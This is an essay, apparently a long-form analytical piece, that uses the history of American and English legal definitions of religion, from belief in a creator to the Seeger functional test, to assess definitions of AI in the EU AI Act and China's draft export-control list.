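# Legal definitions of religion as a precedent for defining AI systems in regulation

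## What a legal definition of religion or of AI has to do

Many laws treat religion differently from other beliefs and activities, and a growing number treat artificial intelligence differently from other software. Each such law needs some way to determine what counts as religion or AI. The US Constitution protects the "free exercise" of religion but never defines the word, as the Supreme Court acknowledged in 1878 in *Reynolds v. United States*, a case about Mormon polygamy. *In search of a legal definition of religion*, a study of the American federal cases, follows the attempts to define it since then and finds that none has won general acceptance. Legal definitions of AI are more recent. Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, defines the "AI system" to which most of the Act applies. Courts and legislatures have tried several ways to decide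 what counts as religion, and most have a close counterpart in AI law, so the older record is some evidence about how the newer definitions will work out.

### Scope definitions and their two errors

A scope definition settles whether a law applies to a thing. The sentence "this regulation applies to AI systems" has no clear meaning until the law defines "AI system", and every duty in the regulation is then limited by that definition. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) distinguishes what a law regulates from whom it regulates, where it applies and when it starts to apply. The difficulty with "religion" and "AI" is mostly in defining what the law regulates.

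A legal definition of religion or AI is over-inclusive if it covers cases that the law's purpose gives no reason to regulate. Weitzel (2025), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, collected a hundred legal and policy definitions of AI from sixty-two jurisdictions and international bodies, and found that a quarter of the jurisdictions use one under which a sundial would count as AI. A definition is under-inclusive if it misses cases that the law's purpose does cover. For example, a statute that defined AI as a machine that achieves its goals would exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because the car does not achieve its goals, even though the legislature meant to regulate such cars. Schuett uses this example against several well-known definitions from computer science.

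Whether a definition makes either error depends on the purpose of the law. A concept of "AI" that includes sundials is a problem only because nobody needs protection from sundials. The same word may therefore need different boundaries in different laws. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for legislative drafters, starts from the assumption that no single correct definition of AI exists.

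Widening a definition to include cases it wrongly missed will usually also bring in more cases it should exclude. Schuett bases the rule against over-inclusion on the EU principle of proportionality, under which Union action may not go further than its objectives require. He bases the rule against under-inclusion on the simpler requirement that a regulation should achieve something. He adds that people must be able to tell in advance whether the law covers them, as required by the EU principle of legal certainty and the US doctrine that an excessively vague statute is void. A definition could have the right scope on average and still be too vague to meet this requirement.

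### Where law has had to define religion

The first setting is exemption from duties that bind everyone else. US draft statutes excused men from combat if their objection to war rested on "religious training and belief", so a claimant whose convictions counted as political instead faced induction or prosecution. In *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006), the Supreme Court let a small church keep using hoasca, a hallucinogenic tea, in its communion while the case continued. Possessing the drug in that tea is a federal crime for anyone without a religious claim. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires American employers to accommodate an employee's religious practice unless doing so would cause undue hardship. An employee can invoke the statute to keep Saturdays free for the Sabbath but not for football. Prisoners also regularly bring cases over diets, religious objects and access to services.

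The second setting is tax. Like other charities, American churches pay no federal income tax, but Congress has also excused them from applying for that status and from filing the annual return that most charities must file. The tax authority therefore has to distinguish churches from other organisations, some of which closely resemble them. In 1957 a federal appeals court granted the local tax exemption for religious bodies to the Washington Ethical Society, a congregation that did not require belief in God. How an organisation is classified affects both its tax bill and the amount of official scrutiny it faces.

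In England and Wales the question also comes up at registration. The Charities Act 2011 lists the advancement of religion among the purposes that can make an organisation a charity, as long as it also benefits the public. The Places of Worship Registration Act 1855 lets an official register a building as a place of religious worship, which opens the way to legally valid weddings there. *Hodkin* (2013) arose because a couple wanted to marry in a Scientology chapel in London that the registrar had refused to register.

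In the United States, an overly broad legal definition of religion can create too many exemptions and, less obviously, can stop a school board from buying ordinary textbooks. The First Amendment uses the word "religion" once for two rules: government may not establish a religion or prohibit its free exercise. Anything that counts as a religion for an exemption may therefore also count as one that government may not establish. *Constitutional "Religion"* (Oldham 2001) describes a 1987 case in which parents complained that public-school textbooks promoted secular humanism. A federal judge in Alabama worked carefully through the Supreme Court's broad statements about religion, concluded that secular humanism was a religion, and held that the schools had unconstitutionally promoted it. An appeals court reversed him on the ground that the books did not advance secular humanism, without deciding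 whether it was a religion.

### Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act

The definition of an AI system is a single long sentence, which drafters adapted from a text of the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. In paraphrase, an AI system is something that:

- runs on machines;
- works, by design, with some degree of independence from people;
- may go on adapting after its release, though it need not;
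- pursues objectives, which its makers may have stated or left implicit;
- infers from its input how to generate outputs;
- produces outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions;
- can, through those outputs, affect a physical or virtual environment.

Most of these parts exclude very little, since nearly all software runs on machines, has some objective and affects something. The definition therefore separates AI from other software mainly by its fifth part, the capacity to infer, which the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat as indispensable.

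Companies are the first to apply the definition. The main duties fall on the "provider", who develops a system or has it developed and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name, and on the "deployer", who uses it for anything beyond personal, non-professional purposes. Importers, distributors and manufacturers who build a system into their products must also decide whether it meets the definition, as must firms outside the Union if people inside it use the output. Firms classify their own products. No authority certifies beforehand whether a program is an AI system, but a national market surveillance authority may review the classification later. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision on what the definition means.

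What follows if software falls inside? For most software, not much. The Act works in tiers, which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview sets out. Nine practices are illegal, among them social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and, since 2 December 2026, systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. Below these sit the "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or rating credit. Providers of high-risk systems will carry the heaviest compliance duties, though not yet: according to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, those rules start in December 2027 for listed uses and in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. A few kinds of system carry transparency duties only. Everything else is, in the Commission's account, free of any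 requirement. That is slightly too generous, because Article 4 obliges providers and deployers of any AI system to support their staff's understanding of AI. But this duty is light, and it became lighter in July 2026, when an amending regulation removed the demand for a "sufficient level" of literacy. (The Act regulates general-purpose AI models, the large models underneath many products, in a separate chapter with its own definition.)

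Article 3(1) is only the first test in the Act, but where it draws the line matters because later provisions cannot bring back a system that it excludes. For example, one hiring tool might have learned from past hiring decisions to rank applicants, while another applies a fixed checklist that a personnel department wrote by hand. Both can reject the same person for the same bad reason. The first is an AI system in a high-risk use, but the second probably falls outside the Act altogether, since the Act's explanatory recital 12 excludes programs that merely execute rules written by people.

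The narrower categories within a law can also be drawn wrongly, and the European Union has already had to redraw one. One way an AI system can count as high-risk under the AI Act is by being a "safety component" of certain regulated products. In recital 7 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators conceded that their original definition of that term risked classifying more systems as high-risk than their dangers justified. They narrowed it to components whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, and gave convenience and performance functions as examples of what it excludes. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows no change to the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1).

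### Why ordinary meaning does not settle either word

A legislature could leave its key word undefined and let judges read it in its ordinary sense, as courts in many countries do with undefined terms. For "religion" and "AI", this only passes the difficulty to the judges. *The Concept of Law* (1961), by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, gives the standard explanation. Hart argued that general words have an "open texture": a core of cases that everyone recognises and a fringe where the rules for using the word do not settle whether it applies. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly keeps out cars, but competent speakers can disagree about roller skates, and a dictionary will not help them because they disagree about what the rule should do. Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) supplies a further reason. Wittgenstein suggested that the things people call games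 share no single feature, only overlapping similarities like those among members of a family. Chess resembles draughts, draughts resembles some card games, and some card games resemble others that have little to do with chess. If "religion" is a word of this kind, then belief in a god, worship, scripture and a moral code may each be common among religions without any of them being necessary. "AI" looks similar, since a chess program, a spam filter and a chatbot have less in common than the shared label suggests.

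Legal scholars disagree about how much this proves. In an exchange reported in Oldham's survey, George Freeman argued in 1983 that religion has no essence and that the search for a constitutional definition was therefore misguided. Andrew Austin replied that looking for a common feature is not philosophically unsound, and that an approach that gives no help in hard cases has little practical value. Austin's second point seems stronger, because a judge must decide yes or no and family resemblance provides no standard for how much resemblance is enough. Eduardo Peñalver, also cited in the survey, pointed out that leaving "religion" undefined means adopting its everyday meaning as the legal one. That choice has to be defended, because constitutional law uses some words, such as "majority", in their everyday sense and others, such as "speech", in a different sense.

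The everyday meaning of "AI" also changes. Schuett quotes John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term, complaining that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more". People have largely stopped using the term for route planners and spam filters. In American usage, "religion" has instead broadened to include new movements and non-theistic traditions. A court that relied on ordinary meaning would therefore probably find that the scope of both terms had changed without a legislature deciding that it should.

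### In what sense religion law is a precedent

Religion law is a precedent for defining AI only in the loose sense that it records how people tried to solve a similar drafting problem and what happened. Lawyers usually use the word for an earlier decision that a later court must follow. American rulings on conscientious objectors do not bind the Court of Justice when it reads Article 3(1), nor are they authority on the subject. The comparison rests on the similarity of the drafting problems and does not require AI to resemble a religion in any way.

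The comparison also has no established place in AI policy. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, lists fifty-five analogies for AI. They include electricity, nuclear weapons, gods and demons, but not the long-standing legal problem of defining religion. The case for the comparison therefore has to come from the two bodies of law.

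The same review gives reasons for caution, since the choice of analogy can affect what people do. Its clearest legal example is a chatbot that produces an unlawful statement. American law shields online services from liability for content that others supply. If a court likens the chatbot to a search engine, the company may get some of that protection, but if the court treats it as a producer of new content, the company may be liable for every falsehood. Still, an analogy seems to influence a decision more often than it determines one. In a 2011 experiment cited in the review, people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured tougher policing, while those who read about it as a "virus" leaned more towards public-health measures, though most of the second group still preferred policing.

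Article 3 of the AI Act, which defines AI systems, also defines importers, distributors and the CE mark. These are product-safety terms, and they encourage a regulator to picture a manufacturer who would rather avoid a duty. Religion law encourages a different picture, of a sincere believer and an official who may overreach. Anyone who applied that picture to AI without examining it would tend to give claimants the benefit of the doubt, but in AI regulation the claimant may well be a company arguing that its product is not AI.

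*AI is Like…* recommends asking which features an analogy highlights, which it hides, and what follows from hiding them. For definitions, this means asking why a given strategy failed. If a definition of religion failed because new groups kept appearing without the listed beliefs, a definition of AI that lists programming techniques can fail the same way, because new techniques also keep appearing. But if the definition failed because American judges may not rule on religious truth, the failure isn't relevant to AI, since judges face no such restriction when they examine software.

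## Definitions by content: belief in God and lists of techniques

The simplest content definition of religion is a list of the religions that the law accepts. English marriage law worked this way from 1753, when Parliament gave the Church of England a near monopoly on weddings, with exceptions for Quakers and Jews. Roman Catholics were not on the list, so they had to marry in an Anglican church by the Anglican rite. The list was easy to apply, but only Parliament could extend it, and other congregations could not hold weddings in their own registered buildings until 1836. The Places of Worship Registration Act 1855 still named Protestants, Catholics and Jews, but added "any other body or denomination of persons". Lord Toulson set out this history in the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Hodkin and another) v Registrar General* (2013). After 1855 officials could no longer rely on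 the list alone and needed some idea of what the named religions had in common, which the courts eventually decided was belief in God.

### Belief in a creator in American law

The U.S. Supreme Court had reached the same answer earlier, in *Davis v. Beason* (1890). The Territory of Idaho made voters swear that they were not polygamists and did not belong to any organisation that taught polygamy as a duty of membership. Samuel Davis, a Mormon, took the oath anyway, and a jury convicted him of conspiring to get onto the electoral register unlawfully. Davis argued that the oath violated his right to free exercise. Justice Stephen Field, writing for the Court, rejected the argument and in doing so defined religion as "one's views of his relations to his Creator" and the duties of reverence and obedience that follow from them.

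Davis's case fits Field's definition fairly well, since Mormons believe in a Creator and Davis's church taught plural marriage as a religious duty. Field ruled against him because polygamy was a crime, and added that to call its advocacy a tenet of religion would "offend the common sense of mankind". The Creator test would exclude people such as Buddhists or members of ethical societies, but they were not before the Court, so the definition entered American law before anyone had tested it on a hard case. Congress later wrote a similar idea into the military draft law, which tied religious belief to a "Supreme Being".

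Maryland's governor appointed Roy Torcaso a notary public, but the state withheld his commission because he would not declare a belief in God, as its constitution required. Torcaso won in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Torcaso v. Watkins* (1961). The Court said that government cannot help religions that believe in God against religions "founded on different beliefs" (quoted in Church Law & Tax's *Pastor, Church & Law*). In a footnote, it listed Buddhism, Taoism, Ethical Culture and Secular Humanism as examples of American religions that do not teach what most people would call belief in God. The Washington Ethical Society, the congregation that won its tax exemption in 1957, belongs to the Ethical Culture movement. The movement's central body, the American Ethical Union, soon cited the footnote in a brief to the same Court as recognition that Ethical Culture is a religion.

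*Torcaso* was about a test for public office, and the justices did not need to define religion to decide it. But their reasoning seems incompatible with the Creator test. If government may not prefer religions that have a god, then a court that reserves the word "religion" for them is breaking that rule. The footnote offered no replacement test. It lists four examples without explaining what they share with Christianity or with each other, so a lower court faced with a fifth group would have learned only that belief in God was unnecessary. The inclusion of Secular Humanism also gave support to the argument in the later Alabama textbook case that public schools were teaching a religion.

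### Reverence to a deity in English law

English judges adopted a test of this kind nine years after the Americans had undermined theirs. The Church of Scientology wanted to register a chapel at East Grinstead under the 1855 Act, but the registrar refused, and the Court of Appeal upheld the refusal in *Segerdal* (1970). Lord Denning read the statutory phrase "place of meeting for religious worship" as a whole and took it to mean a place where people gather mainly "to do reverence to God". The god need not be the Christian one, and might even be unknown, but there had to be a deity. He found Scientology's creed to be a philosophy of human life, without reverence for God.

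The other two judges concentrated on worship. Lord Justice Winn thought worshippers must humble themselves before some power outside their own body and life. Lord Justice Buckley required worship to include at least some of the following: submission, veneration, praise, thanksgiving, prayer or intercession. Neither found any of this in the evidence about Scientology.

Ten years later, Mr Justice Dillon extended the test to charity law in the Chancery Division's *In re South Place Ethical Society* (1980). The society began in 1824 as a Unitarian congregation, gave up prayer in 1869, and by 1980 was holding Sunday lectures and chamber concerts. Its members were agnostics who held that truth, love and beauty are sacred, and that any sincere belief in such qualities is religious. Dillon disagreed, writing that religion concerns "man's relations with God", while ethics concerns people's relations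 with one another. He held that two essential attributes of religion are faith in a god and worship of that god, and he quoted Buckley on the meaning of worship.

Dillon knew that American judges had begun to protect any belief that fills the same place in a person's life as belief in God, but he rejected that approach after considering it seriously. He thought a belief in truth and beauty might be the equivalent of a religion to the people who held it, but "viewed objectively" it was not one.

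His decision has some merit. He used the word "religion" roughly as most people in 1980 would have, and the society could predict the result. The decision also did the society little harm, because Dillon held that its purposes were charitable anyway, as education and as a benefit to the community. A narrow definition of religion matters much less when an excluded body can gain the same advantage another way. His use of *Segerdal* is harder to defend. That case concerned the word "worship" in a statute about registering buildings, whereas charity law concerned the advancement of religion. Dillon did not explain why a test for the use of a chapel should also determine what an organisation is for.

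### Why the English test gave way

Everyone involved agreed that Buddhism is a religion, though on the usual understanding it does not require belief in a god. Denning called Buddhist temples "exceptional cases" without giving a reason. Dillon wrote that he did not know enough about Buddhism to say whether it was an exception. He suggested it might not be, because the eminent English Buddhist Christmas Humphreys had sworn an affidavit disputing that Buddhism denies a supreme being. The writer Kathryn Bromley, in a passage the British Humanist Association later quoted, complained that the courts had never answered the obvious argument that if Buddhism is a religion, religion cannot require a god.

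Bromley's argument seems right. Denning accepted that a Buddhist temple was a place of religious worship although it failed his test, so he must have recognised it by some other standard, which he did not state. Registration practice then extended the exception to Jains and Theosophists. Toulson later saw the unexplained exception as a sign of "something unsound in the supposed general rule".

Parliament corrected charity law first, with wording enacted in 2006 that now stands in the Charities Act 2011. Under that wording, "religion" includes religions that involve belief in more than one god and religions that do not involve belief in a god. This settled the position of Hindus and Buddhists. The definition is circular because it uses the word "religion" to explain what religion includes. It removes a requirement without adding one, so charity officials have to look elsewhere to decide whether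 a new godless group is a religion.

The *Segerdal* test remained the law under the 1855 Act until *Hodkin*, the case of the couple who wanted a Scientology wedding. The High Court judge who first heard the case concluded that Scientology was a religion, but he also thought its practices had not changed in any essential way since 1970, so *Segerdal* bound him to rule against the couple. The UK Supreme Court was free to overrule *Segerdal* and did so unanimously.

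Toulson dropped the requirement of a god partly because it discriminated against Buddhists, Jains, Taoists and others, which he thought unacceptable in modern society. It also made registrars and judges decide theological questions. Scientologists do profess belief in a supreme being, though an abstract and impersonal one, and their services include a prayer to it. An official deciding whether such a being counts as God would have to take sides in a debate that divides Christians themselves. Toulson's example was *Honest to God*, a 1963 bestseller in which an Anglican bishop described God as "the ground of our being" and scandalised many churchgoers.

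In place of the old test Toulson offered what he called a description and not a definitive formula, which he based on a judgment by two Australian judges. A religion, for the purposes of the 1855 Act, is a belief system that:

- is spiritual or non-secular, meaning that it goes beyond what the senses can perceive or science can establish;
- has a group of adherents;
- claims to explain humanity's place in the universe and its relationship with the infinite;
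- teaches its adherents how to live in keeping with that understanding.

Toulson's definition of religion does not require belief in a supreme being. He also widened "worship" to include religious services generally, so that a couple's right to marry in their own meeting place would no longer depend on exactly how they conceived of the infinite.

This is still a content definition. Toulson replaced belief in a god with a broader belief, that there is more to reality than science can reach. The South Place society would fail his test as it failed Dillon's. Toulson's reason for excluding secular beliefs came from marriage law. Couples who want a secular wedding can marry in hotels and other approved premises, where the law forbids any religious service. If Scientology was a religion but its chapel could not be registered, Scientologists could not have used their own marriage service in any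 legally valid wedding in England, a disadvantage that atheists did not share. The distinction between religious and secular belief therefore serves a purpose in the 1855 Act, but that is no argument for drawing it in the same place in other laws. Toulson's test also relies on "the infinite", which is vaguer than "God", and a registrar who must decide whether a doctrine concerns it may again have to answer theological questions.

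### The techniques in Annex I

The European Commission's first definition of an AI system was also a content definition. The proposed *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) defined an AI system as software that can produce outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives set by people, and whose developers used at least one technique from a list in Annex I. As in the final Act, the rest of the definition excluded very little, so the list had to do most of the work of separating AI from other software. It had three groups:

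- machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from data, by "a wide variety of methods including deep learning";
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, in which people encode facts and rules and the program draws conclusions from them, as in the "expert systems" meant to reproduce a specialist's reasoning;
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (a way of revising probabilities as evidence comes in), and search and optimisation methods.

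The Commission expected the list to become outdated, so the proposal let it amend Annex I by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Commission could have updated the list to reflect changes in the market and in technology, based on features similar to those of the techniques already listed. Companies would have had named techniques to check their products against, and the regulator could have added new ones without reopening the whole Act.

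Critics mostly attacked the third group. "Statistical approaches" covers most of what a statistician does, and "search and optimisation" covers a program that finds the shortest delivery route. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute called the definition broad and neutral. Minimize Regret's *Everything is an AI Technique* (2021), a blog post from the month after the proposal, went further by saying that the list included everything, and it welcomed that breadth.

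Legislators were less pleased. Gianna Gancia, an Italian member of the European Parliament, proposed an amendment to distinguish AI from "modelling approaches such as logistic regression" (Parltrack, *Activities of Gianna GANCIA related to 2021/0106(COD)*). Logistic regression is a standard statistical method that turns a weighted sum of facts about a case into a probability. Long before anyone thought of regulating AI, banks were using logistic regression to estimate from an applicant's income and debts how likely they were to miss payments.

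The AI label would have changed almost nothing for a shop that uses regression to forecast ice-cream sales, but it would have mattered a great deal for the bank, because credit scoring is a high-risk use. A wrongly refused applicant has the same complaint whichever technique the bank used. If the law's purpose is to protect that applicant, it should cover the bank's formula. On that view, the list was not over-inclusive in covering it, and the blogger's enthusiasm looks more sensible than it first sounds.

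Gancia's wording contains a better argument for excluding logistic regression. She wanted to leave out logistic regression and other techniques that are "similarly transparent" and that people can explain and interpret. If the law exists because nobody can see why some programs give the results they do, there is less reason to regulate a formula that anyone can inspect. But the name of a technique is a poor guide to how transparent it is. A logistic regression with thousands of inputs can be very hard to follow, while a small decision tree, which is machine learning by any account, may be easy to follow.

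In December 2022 the governments agreed a text that deleted the list in Annex I, along with the Commission's power to amend it, and limited AI systems to those using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The Parliament's version of June 2023 named no techniques and followed the OECD's wording. The final Act's definition relies on the capacity to infer rather than on a list of techniques. Recital 12 keeps only two of Annex I's three groups, machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, as techniques that make inference possible. A recital can help a court interpret the definition but does not bind anyone by itself, so the two groups now serve as illustrations.

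### China's draft export list

Lists of AI technologies are still in use elsewhere. On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries published a draft revision of China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft adds forty technologies, twenty-three of them in AI. It would prohibit the export of fourteen and restrict the other twenty-six, which companies could still export if they complied with the rules. Public consultation ran until 15 November.

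Some entries are much narrower than anything in Annex I. The draft would prohibit the export of core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, core government affairs or key information infrastructure. These entries define a technology partly by its technique and partly by its training data or customer. An exporter will usually know who its customer is but may be less sure whether the state regards a particular dataset as key and sensitive, so the entry on training data is only as clear as the official classification.

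The draft also limits what the list covers. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would apply to a company that deploys abroad a model containing restricted technology, but not to one whose foreign customers use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. They also wouldn't cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. The commerce ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable.

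None of this requires the ministries to define AI. An exporter needs to know whether its technology matches one of the entries, and whether an unlisted program is "really" AI has no legal effect. Annex I was harder to draft because its list was supposed to determine what counted as AI at all.

### When a list works

A list seems to work as a scope definition only if the people who apply it can tell whether a thing is on it, and somebody can change it quickly when it turns out to be wrong.

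Belief in God is easy to identify in a parish church, but it was unclear in disputed cases like Scientology, where courts needed a clear test. In *Segerdal* (1970), the Court of Appeal found no reverence for God in Scientology. In *Hodkin* (2013), the Supreme Court accepted evidence that Scientologists pray to a supreme being, although the trial judge had seen no essential change in their practices between the two cases. The test was also slow to change. Judges and registrars relied on exceptions during the forty-three years between those cases, and during the twenty-six years between *South Place* and Parliament's correction of charity law.

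Annex I did better on both counts but still failed. An engineer can generally tell whether a product uses deep learning or an optimisation method, and the Commission could have added techniques without a new Act. The third group, which included "statistical approaches", was clear but far too wide, and a power designed for adding similar techniques was poorly suited to removing a whole group. So the two conditions are not quite enough. The items must also relate to the reason for regulating, and "statistical approaches" did so only loosely.

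Annex I has not so far missed new techniques as the God test missed new religions, although the comparison with religion would lead one to expect it. The biggest change in AI since 2021 has been the spread of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. These are built with deep learning, which the annex named in its first group of techniques. Five years is a short trial, but on this evidence, what the list wrongly included is a stronger argument against listing techniques than what it would have missed.

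China's draft meets the two conditions fairly well, and its purpose makes mistakes less serious. Companies may freely export anything the ministries leave out, which is how the ministries want most AI to be treated. If the European Union had left a technique out of Annex I, a job applicant rejected by a program built on it would have lost the Act's protection. But China's speed meant that exporters had to start registering certain transfers on the day the draft appeared, a month before the consultation closed. A European regulator would find it difficult to act that quickly, since EU law reserves the essential elements of an act to the legislature, and the scope of the AI Act is clearly one of them.

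Governments could not have fixed the God test by amending it faster, either. A minister with the power to add faiths to an official list or remove them would be deciding which religions deserve recognition, which the neutrality rule in *Torcaso* exists to prevent. Adding a programming technique to an annex or deleting one doesn't affect anyone's equal standing, so legislators can use lists more freely for AI than for religion. But as the Buddhist temples show, if officials begin to excuse logistic regression, or any other technique that plainly fits a definition's wording, they ought to be able to give a reason that would also settle the next case.

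## Definitions by function: the "parallel place" test and the capacity to infer

The American approach that Dillon rejected in *South Place* defines religion functionally, by what a belief does in a person's life rather than by what the person believes in. The U.S. Supreme Court adopted it in *United States v. Seeger* (1965), a case about the military draft. Legislators defining AI have also moved towards functional definitions, partly to avoid listing techniques. Such definitions can cover cases that nobody foresaw, but it is often hard to say what they exclude.

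### Seeger and the place of God

During the First World War, Congress exempted from combat only members of a "well-recognized religious sect" whose creed forbade war. The draft law of 1940 dropped the membership requirement and exempted anyone who opposed all war because of "religious training and belief". Federal appeals courts then disagreed about whether this phrase covered men who followed a strict conscience but did not believe in a god. One court thought it covered a person who would accept martyrdom rather than violate his conscience, while another thought it required belief in a deity. In 1948 Congress defined religious training and belief as belief in a relation to a "Supreme Being" involving duties higher than any duty to other people. The definition excluded political, sociological or philosophical views and "a merely personal moral code".

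Three men who refused induction tested this clause in cases the Court decided together. Rozinski's *What is a religion?* reprints the Court's account of them. Daniel Seeger left open whether a Supreme Being exists, cited Plato, Aristotle and Spinoza, and professed "a religious faith in a purely ethical creed". Arno Jakobson believed in "Godness", the ultimate cause of the universe. Forest Peter believed in a power in nature that helps people order their lives. He supposed this could be called belief in God, but said he didn't use those words. Seeger's case was the hardest because draft officials had denied his claim for exemption solely because he lacked belief in a Supreme Being, and his lawyer admitted that he had no such belief in the usual sense.

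Justice Tom Clark wrote the opinion for a unanimous Court (reproduced on FindLaw). He noted that Congress had taken its definition almost intact from a 1931 judicial opinion that referred to a relation to "God", but had replaced "God" with "Supreme Being". Clark concluded that Congress wanted something broader than the God of the churches. He also pointed to the variety of American religion, with more than 250 sects, and to what he saw as a settled policy of not choosing among them. From these points he derived a test under which a sincere and meaningful belief qualifies if it occupies a place in the holder's life parallel to the place of God in the life of someone who clearly qualifies.

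Clark called the test "essentially an objective one" and hoped officials would find it easier to apply, since they had long experience of ordinary believers. All three men passed. Clark wrote that Seeger's beliefs held the same place in his life as belief in a traditional deity held in the lives of his Quaker friends. Clark limited the ruling to the draft statute, and Time's *Theology Any God Will Do* noted that the Court avoided saying whether an atheist could qualify.

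Clark supported his reading with the work of Paul Tillich, a Protestant theologian. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Seeger*, Tillich thought religion should include all "ultimate concerns", whether or not people express them in traditional religious language. An ultimate concern, for Tillich, is whatever a person takes seriously without reservation and puts before everything else. The government had conceded that Tillich's own views would satisfy the statute. That made it awkward to refuse Jakobson, whose views an appeals court had found strikingly similar.

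But the Court took only part of Tillich's idea. Tillich also thought people could give their ultimate concern to the wrong things, such as their nation or worldly success, and he called this idolatry. A judge who called a claimant's belief idolatry would be ruling on religious truth, which neutrality forbids. The legal test is therefore as broad as Tillich's idea but does not separate true ultimate concerns from false ones.

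### Welsh and the charge of rewriting

Seeger had at least called his belief religious, though he put the word in quotation marks. Elliott Welsh crossed out "my religious training and" on the draft form and said he had formed his beliefs by reading history and sociology. A judge sentenced him to three years in prison for refusing induction. The government conceded that he held his beliefs as strongly as more traditional believers hold theirs.

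The Supreme Court reversed Welsh's conviction in *Welsh v. United States* (1970). In the main opinion (available on Justia), Justice Hugo Black wrote that purely ethical or moral beliefs qualify as religious if they impose a duty of conscience never to take part in war and the person holds them as strongly as traditional religious convictions. Such beliefs "function as a religion" in that person's life. Black gave little weight to Welsh's own statement that he was not religious, because few applicants knew how broadly the law used the word.

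Black read the exclusion of political and philosophical views and personal moral codes as covering people whose beliefs are not deeply held and people whose objection rests solely on policy, pragmatism or expediency. Anyone who passed the *Seeger* test was religious by definition, so that person's views could not be "essentially political" or a "merely personal moral code".

Only three other justices joined this opinion. The fifth vote for Welsh came from Justice John Marshall Harlan, who thought Black had "performed a lobotomy" on the statute. Harlan had joined *Seeger* but now called that a mistake. He accepted that judges may stretch a word to carry out a legislature's policy in circumstances it did not foresee, but he thought Black had stretched "religious" to replace that policy with another. The 1948 committee report had cited the appeals court that required belief in a deity, and Congress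 had expressly contrasted religion with personal morality. Harlan also found that four of the five relevant dictionary senses of "religion" involved a supreme being or an organised group.

Justice Harlan voted for Welsh anyway, because he thought a law that exempted believers in God but not equally conscientious unbelievers violated the ban on establishing religion. He would have extended the exemption openly, as a constitutional remedy, to anyone with equally strong moral convictions.

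Harlan seems right about the statute. On Black's reading, the exclusion of personal moral codes has almost no effect, since it applies only to people who would have failed the test anyway. Harlan's approach would have exempted roughly the same men but made clear that the judges had changed the law. Congress had deleted the words "Supreme Being" in 1967, too late to affect Welsh's case, but had kept the exclusion.

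### Whether the test has a limit

If religion is whatever matters most to a person, almost anything can be a religion. Rozinski gives the example of someone whose religion is "worshipping the almighty dollar", and says the Constitution must mean something narrower. A definition based on strength of commitment does not easily exclude this person, because people can be as devoted to money, a football club or a political party as others are to God.

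Some evidence suggests that the exemption grew. Quaker Voice reports that by 1972 the draft was exempting more than 130 conscientious objectors for every 100 men it inducted. Most applicants were nonreligious or came from churches that did not teach pacifism. But *Seeger* and *Welsh* cannot explain all of this. The unpopularity of the Vietnam War also encouraged applications, and the government was drafting fewer men as it withdrew its troops, which by itself raised the ratio.

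One reply to the charge is that the draft law had other limits. An objector had to oppose all war, so a man who worshipped money would qualify only if that belief led him to do so. He also had to be sincere, which Clark treated as a question of fact in every case. And an exempt objector could still have to do civilian work, which made a false claim less attractive.

Another reply, which follows from Harlan's argument, is that the law's purpose may require a broad definition. If Congress wanted to avoid forcing people to violate their deepest convictions, Welsh needed the exemption as much as a Quaker did. On that view, the old definition was too narrow and the Court corrected it. This seems to me a good defence of the result in *Welsh*, but it defends an exemption for conscience and doesn't explain why "religion" should have this meaning elsewhere in the law.

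Suppose a devoted young environmentalist in 1970 believed that his duty to the living world came before his career and his country. He had gone to jail for blocking a logging road, and he refused to fight because every war destroys land and the creatures on it. He would probably have passed the test, because his belief was sincere, it came before everything else in his life, and it forbade him to take part in any war. He would have failed if he had objected only to the war in Vietnam, or had argued only that armies waste fuel.

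Now suppose he wants time off work for an annual vigil at a threatened forest. The federal agency that enforces the employment provisions of the Civil Rights Act later adopted the *Seeger* and *Welsh* standard for religious belief. The requirement to oppose all war has no counterpart there. He still has to show that he is sincere and that the vigil follows from his belief, and the employer can plead undue hardship, but the definition itself now does much more of the work. (British employment law avoids this difficulty by protecting philosophical belief under its own name.)

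The Supreme Court retreated in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Amish parents had refused to send their children to school after the eighth grade, although state law required attendance until sixteen. The Court excused them under the Free Exercise Clause, but Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a way of life based on purely secular considerations would not have been enough. He gave the example of Henry David Thoreau, who rejected the values of his society and went to live by Walden Pond, a choice Burger called "philosophical and personal rather than religious". Justice William Douglas objected that this contradicted *Seeger* and *Welsh*.

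The environmentalist closely resembles Thoreau, so he might be religious under the draft law but not under the Constitution. Lawyers can reconcile the cases formally, because *Seeger* and *Welsh* interpreted a statute. Burger's caution also makes practical sense, because people can bring constitutional claims against many kinds of law. But although he restored a limit, he gave no test for separating the philosophical from the religious. He did not need one, because nobody doubted that the Amish were religious.

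### From human cognition to inference

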